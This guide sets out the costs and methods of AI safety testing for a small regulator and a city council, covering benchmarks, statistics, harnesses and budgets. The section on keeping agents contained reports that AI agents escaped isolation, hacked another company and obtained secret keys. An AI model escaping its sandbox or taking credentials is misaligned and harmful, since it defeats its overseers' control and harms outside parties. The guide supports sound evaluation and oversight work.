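Hugging Face estimates that one run of MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions with 24 hours for each, costs about $5,500. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for the language model that judges the results. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also offers a version that checks only the code and costs about $4,200.

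Those estimates are based on older models, so current prices could be very different. GPU costs are harder to avoid, because the agent needs the GPU hours whichever model it uses.

### What the token bill leaves out

#### Writing and checking the tasks

Language models have made it cheap to draft agent tasks. Luo and colleagues spent about $0.64 in model fees on each SecProbe project, or roughly $226 for all 353. Experts assessed a selection of the tasks and considered 92% suitable. In a separate review of 100 repairs that had passed the hidden tests, experts found eight incomplete.

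The paper does not report what the experts cost. If a security specialist charging $150 an hour spent an hour on each of the 353 projects, the review would cost $52,950, more than ten times the budget for running the test. Most institutions would do better to use tasks that specialists have already checked and pay for a review of a small sample.

#### Comparing agents with people

A regulator can learn little from a score of 40% without knowing how well a skilled person would do. Finding out requires a human baseline, in which people attempt the same tasks under similar conditions.

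METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, collected 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills. Each attempt could last up to eight hours. In a later study, METR assumed that skilled work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the 71 attempts would cost up to $85,200 in labour. Hugging Face puts the computing cost of running an agent through RE-Bench once at $140 to $840.

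Even METR sometimes estimates human work rather than measuring it directly. The later study compares agents with volunteers who compete to speed up the training of a small language model. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but METR calls the figure very uncertain. For the agents, METR allowed up to $10,000 per run for each of six models.

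An institution can often avoid the expense of testing people by choosing a benchmark that already has human results. Those results are only useful if the people had the same tools and time as the agent.

#### Keeping the agent contained

SecProbe runs each attempt in a new isolated environment on a shared computer, with two processor cores and a two-hour limit, and deletes the environment afterwards. This setup is cheap to run and suits tests in which the agent repairs software. Tests that ask a capable model to attack computers need stronger isolation, and somebody has to check that the agent cannot reach the internet, the institution's own network or stored passwords.

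Even AI companies have failed to contain their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI said two of its most powerful systems had escaped from isolation and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also obtained secret keys inside OpenAI. A regulator with only a few technical staff should not assume it can contain a leading model with a standard set-up.

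More realistic tests also cost more to contain. In a cyber range, the agent attacks a simulated network in several stages, as a real intruder would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used ranges to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Kassianik and colleagues cite this work as an example of testing with million-token budgets. A million input tokens cost $10 at GPT-6 Astra's price, so the fees for each attempt can be modest. Those fees do not include the specialist labour needed to build the network, keep it separate from real ones and reset it after each attempt.

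#### Investigating what went wrong

After the July attack, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, into its offices for a few days. METR's report on the incident was 91 pages long. The researchers used AI models to help analyse the agents' actions, but METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis often relied too much on the agents' own reasoning. People therefore still had to check it.

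The labour alone can cost more than most tests described so far. For example, three people working full time for four weeks at $150 an hour would cost $72,000, excluding the fees for using models to read the logs. This figure is illustrative and is not what METR paid. An institution that runs agents should set aside some money for investigating surprising results, because the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

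#### Trials with people

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people in practice by running a randomised trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed. For biology, the tasks have to be safe stand-ins for the dangerous work, and participants need a laboratory and supervision.

Such trials are expensive because they need many participants. If 10% of people would succeed without the model and 25% with it, a trial needs about 100 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each of the 200 participants works for 40 hours at $25 an hour, their pay comes to $200,000. The laboratory, materials, supervisors and ethical review are extra.

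A smaller trial could easily miss the effect, so finding none would be poor evidence of safety. A regulator that receives such a study from a developer should check the number of participants before reading the conclusion. It should also check which model the participants used, since a trial takes months and newer models may appear before the results do.

### Price ranges by type of test

Each price below is for one model or one agent, except in the last two rows, which concern people. The prices come from different years and models, so they are more useful for estimating a budget than for comparing benchmarks.

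| Type of test | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer safety test | Model fees at Sonnet 5.5's prices, one trial per item | About $1 to $4,300 |
| Security agent with a $2.10 limit | 93 or 117 runs, excluding models that refused most tasks | About $29 to $95 |
| Repair of software flaws | 353 runs with one scaffold | About $280, estimated |
| Attacks on a consumer assistant | About 1,000 runs | $50 to $500 as stated, or $26 to $1,050 recalculated |
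| General agent capability | One benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $0.19 to $2,829 |
| AI research tasks | One pass through MLE-Bench or PaperBench, with GPUs | About $5,500 to $9,500 |
| Human baseline | 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours | Up to $85,200 in labour, estimated |
| Trial with people | Pay for 200 participants for 40 hours each | $200,000, illustrative |

### A budget for the regulator

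The hypothetical regulator cannot afford a trial with human participants to check whether the developer's new model stays below its danger thresholds. But it can run its own tests of part of the claim about cyberattacks and pay specialists to examine the evidence on biological weapons.

The budget assumes the new model has the same prices as GPT-6 Astra: $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It includes Cybench, with a higher spending limit than Kassianik and colleagues used, and five long attack scenarios in a simulated network. A $200 limit on each long run would pay for 15 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

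| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | WMDP and SOSBench with long reasoning | $1,700 |
| Short hacking tasks | 39 tasks × 3 trials × 2 scaffolds, at most $10 a run | $2,340 |
| Long attack scenarios | 5 scenarios × 10 trials, at most $200 a run | $10,000 |
| Both attack tests on a model already on sale | Same runs and limits | $12,340 |
| Faults and repeated runs | Half of the four amounts above | $13,190 |
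| The regulator's technical staff | 160 hours at $75 | $12,000 |
| Security specialists | 120 hours at $150 | $18,000 |
| Biology specialists | 2 people × 40 hours at $150 | $12,000 |
| Servers and storage | Allowance | $3,000 |
| Total | | $84,570 |

The hours, limits and server allowance are assumptions. The model fees are close to a worst case, because many runs will finish below their limits. The 120 hours are for security specialists to adapt an existing range, check its isolation and read the most important logs. The staff costs could easily be too low, especially if the regulator has to build the attack scenarios from scratch.

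Testing a second model nearly doubles the fees for the attack tests, but it gives the regulator something to compare the result with. If the new model does much better than one already on sale, the developer will have to explain why it still falls below the threshold. The second model also helps expose faulty tests, since if a model known to be capable fails every task in a test, the test is probably broken.

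The regulator can spend in stages. It can first ask the developer for its full logs and any study with human participants, then pay the biology specialists to review them. Next, it can run the short hacking tasks, which cost $2,340 for the new model. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of these tasks, so a strong new model may solve nearly all of them. The regulator would then need the long scenarios to learn how much further the model's abilities go.

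If the developer has no study with human participants, the biology specialists can point that out, but they cannot run one for $12,000. The regulator would then have to treat that part of the claim as unproven or require the developer to pay for a trial.

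## How to cut the cost, and when cutting spoils the result

An institution can often use far fewer of a benchmark's items and still learn which of two models is safer. It needs many more to estimate how often a model fails, especially when failures are rare. It should therefore work out how many items it needs for its decision before looking for savings.

### How many items a decision needs

Suppose 30 of 1,200 answers are unsafe, a rate of 2.5%. Another 1,200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different count, so evaluators report a range as well as a rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates near zero. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of answers, the two ends of the range are:

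(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Thirty unsafe answers in 1,200 is a rate of 2.5%, with a range of about 1.8% to 3.5%. Three in 120 is the same rate, but the range is about 0.9% to 7.1%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower end of the second range below zero.

The wider range may be good enough. In this example, 120 items are enough if the council would reject only a chatbot that gives unsafe answers more than 10% of the time, but not if its limit is 5%. Comparing two products takes more items. A tester needs about 900 items for each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 2.5% and one of 5%. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many items.

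A model that passes every trial can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 120 trials could still fail 2.5% of the time, and one with none in 1,200 could fail 0.25% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 if one fails.

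At the council's token prices, 3,000 answers and their labels cost about $28. Confirming that the answers are safe costs more, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers would flag about 150 of them, and checking those by hand would cost $375.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated attempts at one question are not. If a tester runs N items r times each, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same item, the answers are worth about this many separate items:

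N × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

If answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.5, running 200 items five times each produces 1,000 answers but only about as much information as running 333 items once. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found a similar effect with prompts. HELM ran every item with three different sets of worked examples. For the same number of model calls, the researchers got more reliable scores by running more items with one randomly chosen set each. An institution that uses a public benchmark, where extra items are free, should therefore add items before it adds repeats.

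### How item response theory chooses items

Some test items are much more informative than others. If every model refuses a crude request for bomb instructions, that request doesn't help tell the models apart. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how informative each item is.

The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

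P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a safety benchmark, passing usually means answering safely. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. To estimate a and b, researchers need item-by-item results from many models that have already taken the full test. They can then calculate how much information an item would provide about a model of a given ability:

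I = a² × P × (1 − P)

For a model with an ability of 0, an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 provides 1 unit of information. If the difficulty were −3, the model would pass 99.8% of the time and the item would provide only 0.01 units, so it would take about 100 such items to match the first one. An item with a difficulty of 0 but a discrimination of 0.5 provides 0.06 units, so it would take 16 of those.

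A tester can use these figures to build a short fixed test that every model takes. In adaptive testing, the harness instead starts with a guess at the model's ability, asks the most informative item, updates the guess based on the answer and repeats. Adaptive tests usually need fewer items, but each model answers different ones, so an auditor can't compare two models item by item.

### From 14,000 questions to 100

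Three studies from 2023 and 2024 established that ordinary skill benchmarks contain far more items than a ranking needs. Perlitz and colleagues reanalysed the HELM results of 37 models and found that the ranking hardly changed when they used only a tenth of the examples. They then designed Flash-HELM, which tests a new model in stages, starting with a sample of 20 examples. If the model clearly ranks near the bottom, testing stops. Otherwise it goes on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, and only the strongest models take the full test. On seven new models, this reduced computation by a factor of up to 200 and changed the ranks only slightly.

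The same researchers advise against saving money by dropping whole subjects. In their simulations, choosing different subjects often changed the ranking and the winner. On a safety benchmark, it is likewise safer to keep every category of harm and use fewer items from each.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find items whose results represent those of many others. Rankings of 87 combinations of model and prompt were more accurate with one to 30 of these items than with random samples. The method needs each model's confidence in the right answer, which suppliers of commercial models often don't reveal.

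*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used item response theory to estimate scores as well as rankings. It used the past results of 395 models to group questions that were similar in difficulty and in the abilities they required, then kept one question from each group. It weighted each of these by the size of its group and used the statistical model to estimate results on the questions left out. With 100 of the 14,000 questions in the MMLU exam, the estimates were off by about two percentage points on average and rarely by more than four.

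Much of that saving is possible without any theory. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, a plain random sample of 100 would be off by about four points on average, and one of 400 by about two. Choosing the items well therefore cut the number needed roughly fourfold. The rest of the 140-fold cut came from accepting an error of two points.

### Shortened safety tests

Safety benchmarks are just as repetitive. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 29 to 82 models each. It checked whether a subset of items ranked ten models, none of them used to choose the items, in the same order as the full benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how many items adaptive testing needed to first reach 0.90, and the correlation that the same number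 of random items achieved.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology only) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 (never reached 0.90) | 0.97 |

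Using six adaptively chosen items instead of 5,694 saves 99.9%, but random items soon match adaptive testing as more are added. On AIR-Bench this took about 50 random items, which would cost 47 cents at the council's prices. On HarmBench random items did as well from the start, and on SafetyBench about 556 of them reached 0.90, which adaptive testing could not. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend their method for expensive tests that an institution will repeat on many models. For a one-off test they suggest running the full benchmark, because fitting the statistical model may take more effort than it saves.

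*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, also measured how well short tests recover the score itself, using eight benchmarks and 192 models. With about ten items, choosing them adaptively gave 18–34% less error than choosing them at random on HarmBench and two other benchmarks. With 50 items, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight.

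Their results are also a reason not to use one short test for "safety" in general. The models differed mainly in how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on the hard version of OR-Bench, so an institution that needs both results should shorten each test separately.

### Why rare failure rates don't survive the cuts

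A tester who only wants to rank models can drop the items on which they all behave alike, but a failure rate depends on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed all the items on which their models had behaved alike. That makes sense for a ranking, but the shortened test would miss a new model's failure on a request that every earlier model handled safely, and that failure may be the most important result.

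The remaining error is also too large for measuring rare failures. A fixed 25-item truthfulness test estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for random items. This error hardly matters when comparing models that score 50% and 80%, but it is about twice the failure rate of a model that fails 2.5% of the time.

A statistical model can produce a precise-looking failure rate from ten answers, but only by assuming that the new AI model fails in the same pattern as earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates will be worse for a model that gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong, and they recommend updating the test items using results from newer models. Safety testers often want to find such unusual models, so there is no good substitute for running many trials to measure rare failures.

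### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face estimates that the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks could be cut by a factor of 100 to 200, but that of agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The estimate for agent tests comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks.

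Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. The eight in the study had 45 to 307 tasks each, and every remaining task still needs a full run. For all but one, the past results covered only 13 to 38 agents, usually with one attempt per task, so a task's recorded difficulty depends partly on luck. Success on one task also only weakly predicts success on another, with average correlations between 0.03 and 0.30, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard.

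The best selection method still ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even for scaffolds that had played no part in choosing the tasks. Its score estimates were less accurate for these new scaffolds. The study measures that accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average score for every agent. R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65, and below zero on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web.

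The filter would be a bad choice for the regulator because it removes every task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents could solve, and those tasks are the most likely to reveal a new and dangerous ability.

Another approach needs no past results. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from their descriptions alone, on ten agent benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, the most accurate way to estimate a success rate was to sort the tasks into categories, using features such as the software project involved and the length of the description, and take one from each category in turn. In one case this cut a programming benchmark from 500 tasks to 100 and the bill from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 percentage points. A random sample of 100 tasks would typically have been off by about three points. Because this is a single case,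 some of the accuracy may be luck.

Choosing the tasks that a language model rated most difficult was a better way to find failures. The agent failed 53.0% of those tasks, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. This is useful to a developer looking for faults to fix, but an auditor who reported 53.0% as the agent's failure rate would nearly double the true figure.

Adaptive testing saves even less when testing agents. Luo and colleagues needed up to 29.5% fewer tasks to estimate agents' ability to repair security flaws. The maximum saving would reduce the cost for one model and scaffold from $280 to about $197.

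Cutting the number of attempts is riskier than cutting tasks. If a model fails a long attack scenario in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. With only three attempts, all failures, it could be as high as 63%. The regulator should keep its ten attempts per scenario, even though they account for most of the bill.

### Cheaper judges, stages and batches

A cheaper judge can save a lot of money when there is a lot to mark. According to Hugging Face, marking one paper in PaperBench cost $66 with OpenAI's small o3-mini model and about $830 with the larger o1. Over all 20 papers, the difference is more than $15,000. The council would spend only $3.60 on its judge for the entire test, so switching to a worse one would save it almost nothing.

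A less accurate judge also requires more answers. When the true rate is 2.5%, a tester using a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 needs about five times as many answers to reach the same margin of error as with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95. This holds even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly and corrects for them.

Whichever judge an institution uses, the number of answers its staff check limits what it can claim. If they check 150 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, up to 2% of the passed answers could still be unsafe, however many the judge passed.

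Testing in stages saves labour as well as tokens. An institution can give every candidate a short test, drop the worst, and spend most of its effort on the rest. There are two drawbacks:

- A good product may go out by bad luck. If one chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong and another gets 10% wrong, the worse one will do better on 50 questions about one time in eight, and tie about one time in ten.
- The winner's score will be too flattering. If three chatbots all have a true error rate of 5%, the best of them will score about 2.5% on average over 50 questions. The institution should measure the winner again on new questions and report that result.

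The tester should also decide in advance when each stage ends. Someone who stops testing once the result looks good will report a failure rate that is too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered half-price processing for requests that can wait up to a day. For a question-and-answer test, the only drawback of this batch discount is the wait. It is much less practical for agents or adaptive tests, because each step depends on the answer to the one before. The council couldn't use it for the chatbot's answers, because the supplier's product sends those requests to the model. It could use the discount for the judge, which would save $1.80.

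### Reusing results that someone else has paid for

Developers, universities and auditors often run the same benchmark on the same model, and each pays the full price. Most publish only a final score, so others can't check or reanalyse the answers. Hugging Face argues that using each result from the most expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. It gives no calculation, but the claim is plausible for agent tests, which are hard to shorten.

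Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for evaluation results. Its tools check the files and convert records from popular harnesses, including Inspect AI and HELM. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection. An institution can look there before paying for a run and add its own results afterwards.

Old results apply to a particular version of a model with particular settings and, for an agent, a particular scaffold, so they can't replace the council's test of its own chatbot. They are more useful to the regulator, which could ask the developer for every answer in a shared format and rerun a random sample. If 60 rerun items all matched the developer's records, the regulator could be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the records were wrong. Some answers will differ by chance, so the regulator should first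 run the same items twice to learn how much variation is normal.

An auditor could also use stored answers to check whether the model a supplier is selling is still the one in last year's report. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 16 commercial and open models answer 500 items, compared the answers with earlier records, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. They did not test the method against a model trained to avoid detection.

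Other researchers go further and predict a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does this using the model's answers on other tests and other models' answers on this one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examines why such predictions work better for some benchmarks than for others, looking at factors such as how many scores are available and whether similar benchmarks exist. A prediction can help an institution decide which test to pay for first. Auditors should not report it as a test result, because a model with a new kind of failure would probably get the same prediction as one without it.

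### A cheaper test for the council

Cutting the public benchmarks from 1,000 items to 100 would save the council only about $8, because tokens made up just $11 of its original $2,561 budget. Reducing staff time would save more, and becomes worthwhile when the council wants to compare three products.

Testing all three chatbots in full, in English, would cost about $4,083, including $2,250 for checking 300 answers from each. A two-stage test costs less. The council first puts 50 of its 200 local questions to each chatbot, and staff check every answer. The best chatbot then gets the other 150 local questions, and staff check all of those answers too. It also gets the 1,000 public items. A language model labels the answers to these, and staff check 200 of them, starting with those the model flagged.

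| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing local questions | 200 questions × 6 minutes = 20 hours at $50 | $1,000.00 |
| Connecting the harness and doing a trial run | 16 hours at $50 | $800.00 |
| First stage, checking | 50 questions × 3 products × $2.50 | $375.00 |
| Second stage, checking local answers | 150 × $2.50 | $375.00 |
| Second stage, checking public items | 200 × $2.50 | $500.00 |
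| Tokens | 1,300 answers and 1,000 labels | $11.19 |
| Total | | $3,061.19 |

This saves about $1,020, or a quarter of the cost. But the council learns little about the two chatbots it rejects, and it may reject one that was slightly better than the winner. If two chatbots score within a few questions of each other, the council can ask both the remaining 150 questions for about $376 more.

The 150 new questions are enough for a fairly strict decision. Suppose the council will launch the chatbot only if the whole 95% range for its error rate on local questions is below 5%. The chatbot can then make at most two mistakes, and one with a true error rate of 1% would pass about four times in five. If the council saved $500 by writing only 100 questions in total and using 50 of them in the second stage, no chatbot could pass, because even a perfect score would leave the top of the range at about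 7%.

The council saves most when it repeats the test after the supplier changes the model. The questions and the harness already exist, so the council does not pay the $1,800 for writing and set-up again, except for the time needed to update answers when local rules change. Running all 200 local questions again and checking every answer would cost about $501. The council should keep the questions private, because a supplier that had seen them could correct those 200 answers and leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged.

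## Running a test with a small team

Running the council's 1,200-item test should take staff about 31 hours, on top of the 20 hours colleagues spend writing local questions. Nearly half of the 31 hours is for checking answers, which requires knowledge of the local rules but no technical skill.

| Step | Skill needed | Hours (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the benchmark and check its licence | Careful reading | 2 |
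| Get permission for the test | Understanding of the supplier's contract | 1, plus the wait for a reply |
| Install a harness and connect the chatbot | Typed commands, perhaps some Python | 6 |
| Run ten items | Typed commands or a web form | 1 |
| Read the ten transcripts | Knowledge of local rules | 1 |
| Fix the settings | Basic statistics | 2 |
| Run the whole set | Mostly waiting | 1 |
| Check 300 answers by hand | Knowledge of local rules | 15 |
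| Archive everything | Good record-keeping | 2 |

These estimates split the set-up and checking time in the council's original budget. A team that has never run a harness could easily take twice as long on the technical steps.

### Obtaining the items

A benchmark usually consists of software and data, which may have different licences. Some licences forbid commercial use, so an audit firm may be unable to use a benchmark in paid work even if a council can use it freely. The institution should keep dated copies of both licences. It should also keep a copy of the data if the licence allows, because links often stop working.

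Some well-known benchmarks are hard to get. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists benchmarks for common risks along with their availability. In January 2026, anyone could download BIPIA, Microsoft's test for instructions hidden in documents, but testers had to ask the security company Lakera for PINT, its benchmark of prompt attacks. MLCommons had published early results from a jailbreak benchmark but had not released the benchmark itself.

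Some developers keep their test questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI testing centre. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised that the information could also be used for harm. Without the questions, a regulator cannot check the scoring or test a new model itself.

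*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that there is no standard way to get access to private test items. The regulator would have to ask the owner to give it supervised access or to run the test for it.

### Getting permission

AI companies commonly forbid users from trying to bypass a model's safeguards without permission, and some suspend accounts that send harmful requests. The council's questions about permits should cause no trouble, but its HarmBench requests about hate might. The account probably belongs to the chatbot's supplier, which pays another company for the underlying model, so a suspension could also shut down the chatbot for the supplier's other customers.

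The council should get written permission from the supplier and ask it to confirm that the model company agrees. The permission should cover the dates, the kinds of request, their approximate number and the account that will send them. It should also name somebody to call if a filter blocks the test.

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs the contract. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, has drafted a contract clause that would let the government test AI systems for bias, truthfulness and safety. A small council has less bargaining power, but it can ask every bidder for a similar right to test.

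Researchers without a contract are in a weaker position. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue testers who followed agreed rules for reporting flaws, or suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualified, so that companies could not favour friendly testers. But a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, so written permission is still safer for the council.

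### Choosing a harness

The table compares the main free options.

| Tool | What it offers | How people use it | Languages | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | More than 120 benchmarks, including agent tests | Typed commands; Python for changes | Mainly English | Inspect Evals 0.30.0, 23 November 2026 |
| Project Moonshot | Tests and simulated attacks for chatbots and other applications | Web forms; no programming if the application has a suitable connection | Depends on the benchmark; sets for Singapore and South-East Asia in development | Starter kit 1.0, January 2026 |
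| AILuminate practice set | MLCommons' public safety prompts | Through Moonshot or another harness | No Spanish version | Version 1.0 |

#### Inspect and its collection of tests

Inspect is a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks for it. After installing both, the tester types a command that names a benchmark and a target model. The tester can then read each conversation and the judge's decision in a companion program (UK AI Security Institute, *Log Viewer*). Connecting a supplier's chatbot, rather than a model that Inspect already supports, would probably require a short Python program.

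An ordinary office computer can run most question-and-answer tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 35 GB of free disk space, and 100 GB should be enough for the whole collection. Most tests need 0.5 GB of free memory, but some agent tests need up to 32 GB.

Maintaining benchmarks takes more effort than a small institution can spare. Abbas and colleagues report on eight months of maintaining more than 70 benchmarks. Volunteers worked in five-week groups to rewrite published benchmarks for Inspect, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. They then ran leading models on part of each benchmark and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Scores differed by this much fairly often, because papers left out settings such as the temperature. To save money, volunteers often checked only 10–20% of the items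 or spent at most $100, so they could have missed rare faults.

*Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding request from Arcadia Impact, which maintained the collection at the time, estimated that about three full-time staff would cost £90,000 for three months. The existing budget covered only 1.2 staff. Users at the UK and US government institutes had reported crashes and faults that produced no error message, and an update to a Hugging Face library had stopped some tests from working.

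Generality Labs, a non-profit, now maintains the collection. In May 2026 the project stopped accepting new test code because it could no longer maintain quality in a single package. Developers now keep new tests in their own repositories, and the project lists them after "fairly minimal" checks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. A small team should therefore prefer tests from the main package and try out any others with particular care.

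The package also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on 25 September, and version 0.30.0 followed 59 days later. Testers should record which version they install and avoid updating it until the test is over.

#### Project Moonshot

Moonshot, a tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is easier for people who do not program. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run a test entirely through buttons and forms. The tester selects the application, pastes in a key (a code that identifies the paying account), chooses a risk and the number of prompts, and clicks "Run". Moonshot gives the application a grade from A to E and produces a file with every prompt, answer and label. The institution should download this file because the grade alone does not show which answers failed.

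Those instructions cover four risks, while IMDA's newer starter kit covers five, including bias in decisions, so Moonshot's menus may not match the kit exactly. The instructions use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. For AILuminate, Moonshot uses a version of Llama Guard instead, because IMDA found that it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. Testers should check how many of MLCommons' 12,000 practice prompts their copy of Moonshot contains.

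Suppliers can use Moonshot too. IMDA's *moonshot cicd* describes a version that software developers can build into their release process, so the tests rerun automatically when they change the application. The council could ask its supplier to use this version and share the results, while keeping its local questions private.

#### Tools from NIST

NIST's tools are less suitable for the council. In 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks reduce an AI system's performance. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported that outside organisations can submit their own test data to NIST, which will run leading models on it without letting developers train on it. The programme began in July 2026 by testing models that process both images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It might one day help a regulator with its own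 specialist questions, but it tests models rather than a council's chatbot.

#### Which tool to use

The council should try Moonshot first, if the supplier lets other software send questions to the chatbot. If the chatbot exists only as a web page, staff can type in the questions and copy the answers into a spreadsheet. At a minute each, the 200 local questions would take under four hours. All 1,200 items would take 20 hours and cost $1,000, so the council would do better to use only about 100 of the public items.

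The regulator needs Inspect, which can run agent tests such as Cybench and keeps detailed logs. Inspect alone will not be enough for the regulator's long attack scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* explains that large-scale testing also requires somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to control and audit calls to model suppliers.

### Trying ten items

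The first ten items should include every type of item in the test, so the council might choose five local questions, three offensive requests and two harmless requests that sound dangerous. Somebody should then read the full record of each, including the exact text the harness sent, the whole answer and the judge's label.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends alternating between small and larger trial runs until everything works. It also warns against using the same items to adjust prompts or settings and to produce the final score, because the adjustments may then suit those items unusually well. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final result.

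That split could suit a regulator trying to draw out a model's full ability. But it would leave the council with as few as 40 local questions for its final result, too few for its 5% limit on errors. The council is testing a finished product and has no reason to adjust its prompts. It can spend half an hour writing five extra local questions for the trial and keep all 200 for the real test.

### Common faults

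Many faults produce a believable score and no error message. The table lists the signs to look for.

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompt format | A capable model scores near zero, or gives right answers that the harness rejects | Correct the format and compare with a published score |
| Supplier's filter counted as the model's refusal | Identical short messages or error codes, often with no output tokens | Give blocked requests their own label |
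| Judge changed version | The score moves, but the answers look much the same | Have the judge label an old set of answers again |
| Truncated answers | Many answers have exactly the maximum length, stop in mid-sentence or are blank | Raise the length limit and rerun those items |
| Broken link to data | The harness crashes or loads fewer items than expected | Count the items and use a saved copy |
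| Poorly configured hosted model | The score is well below published results | Try a second hosting company |
| Model looks up the answers | The transcript shows searches for the benchmark | Turn off internet access, unless the test requires it |

If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may use up the whole length limit, so the output is cut off before the answer starts. Depending on the judge, the blank answer may be scored as harmful or as safe.

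How to count a blocked request depends on what the institution is testing. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 1,000 requests and refuses 740, while the supplier's filter blocks the other 200. A council testing the product its residents will use can report a failure rate of 6%, because the filter is part of that product. The model alone failed on 7.5% of the 800 requests that reached it. For a regulator assessing what the model is capable of, the 200 blocked requests provide no evidence either way.

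To detect a change in the judge, the institution can keep 50 answers that people have labelled and have the judge label them again before each new test. If the judge's labels matched people's on 46 answers last year but only 40 now, its behaviour has probably changed. Staff should then measure its error rates again before comparing the two years' results.

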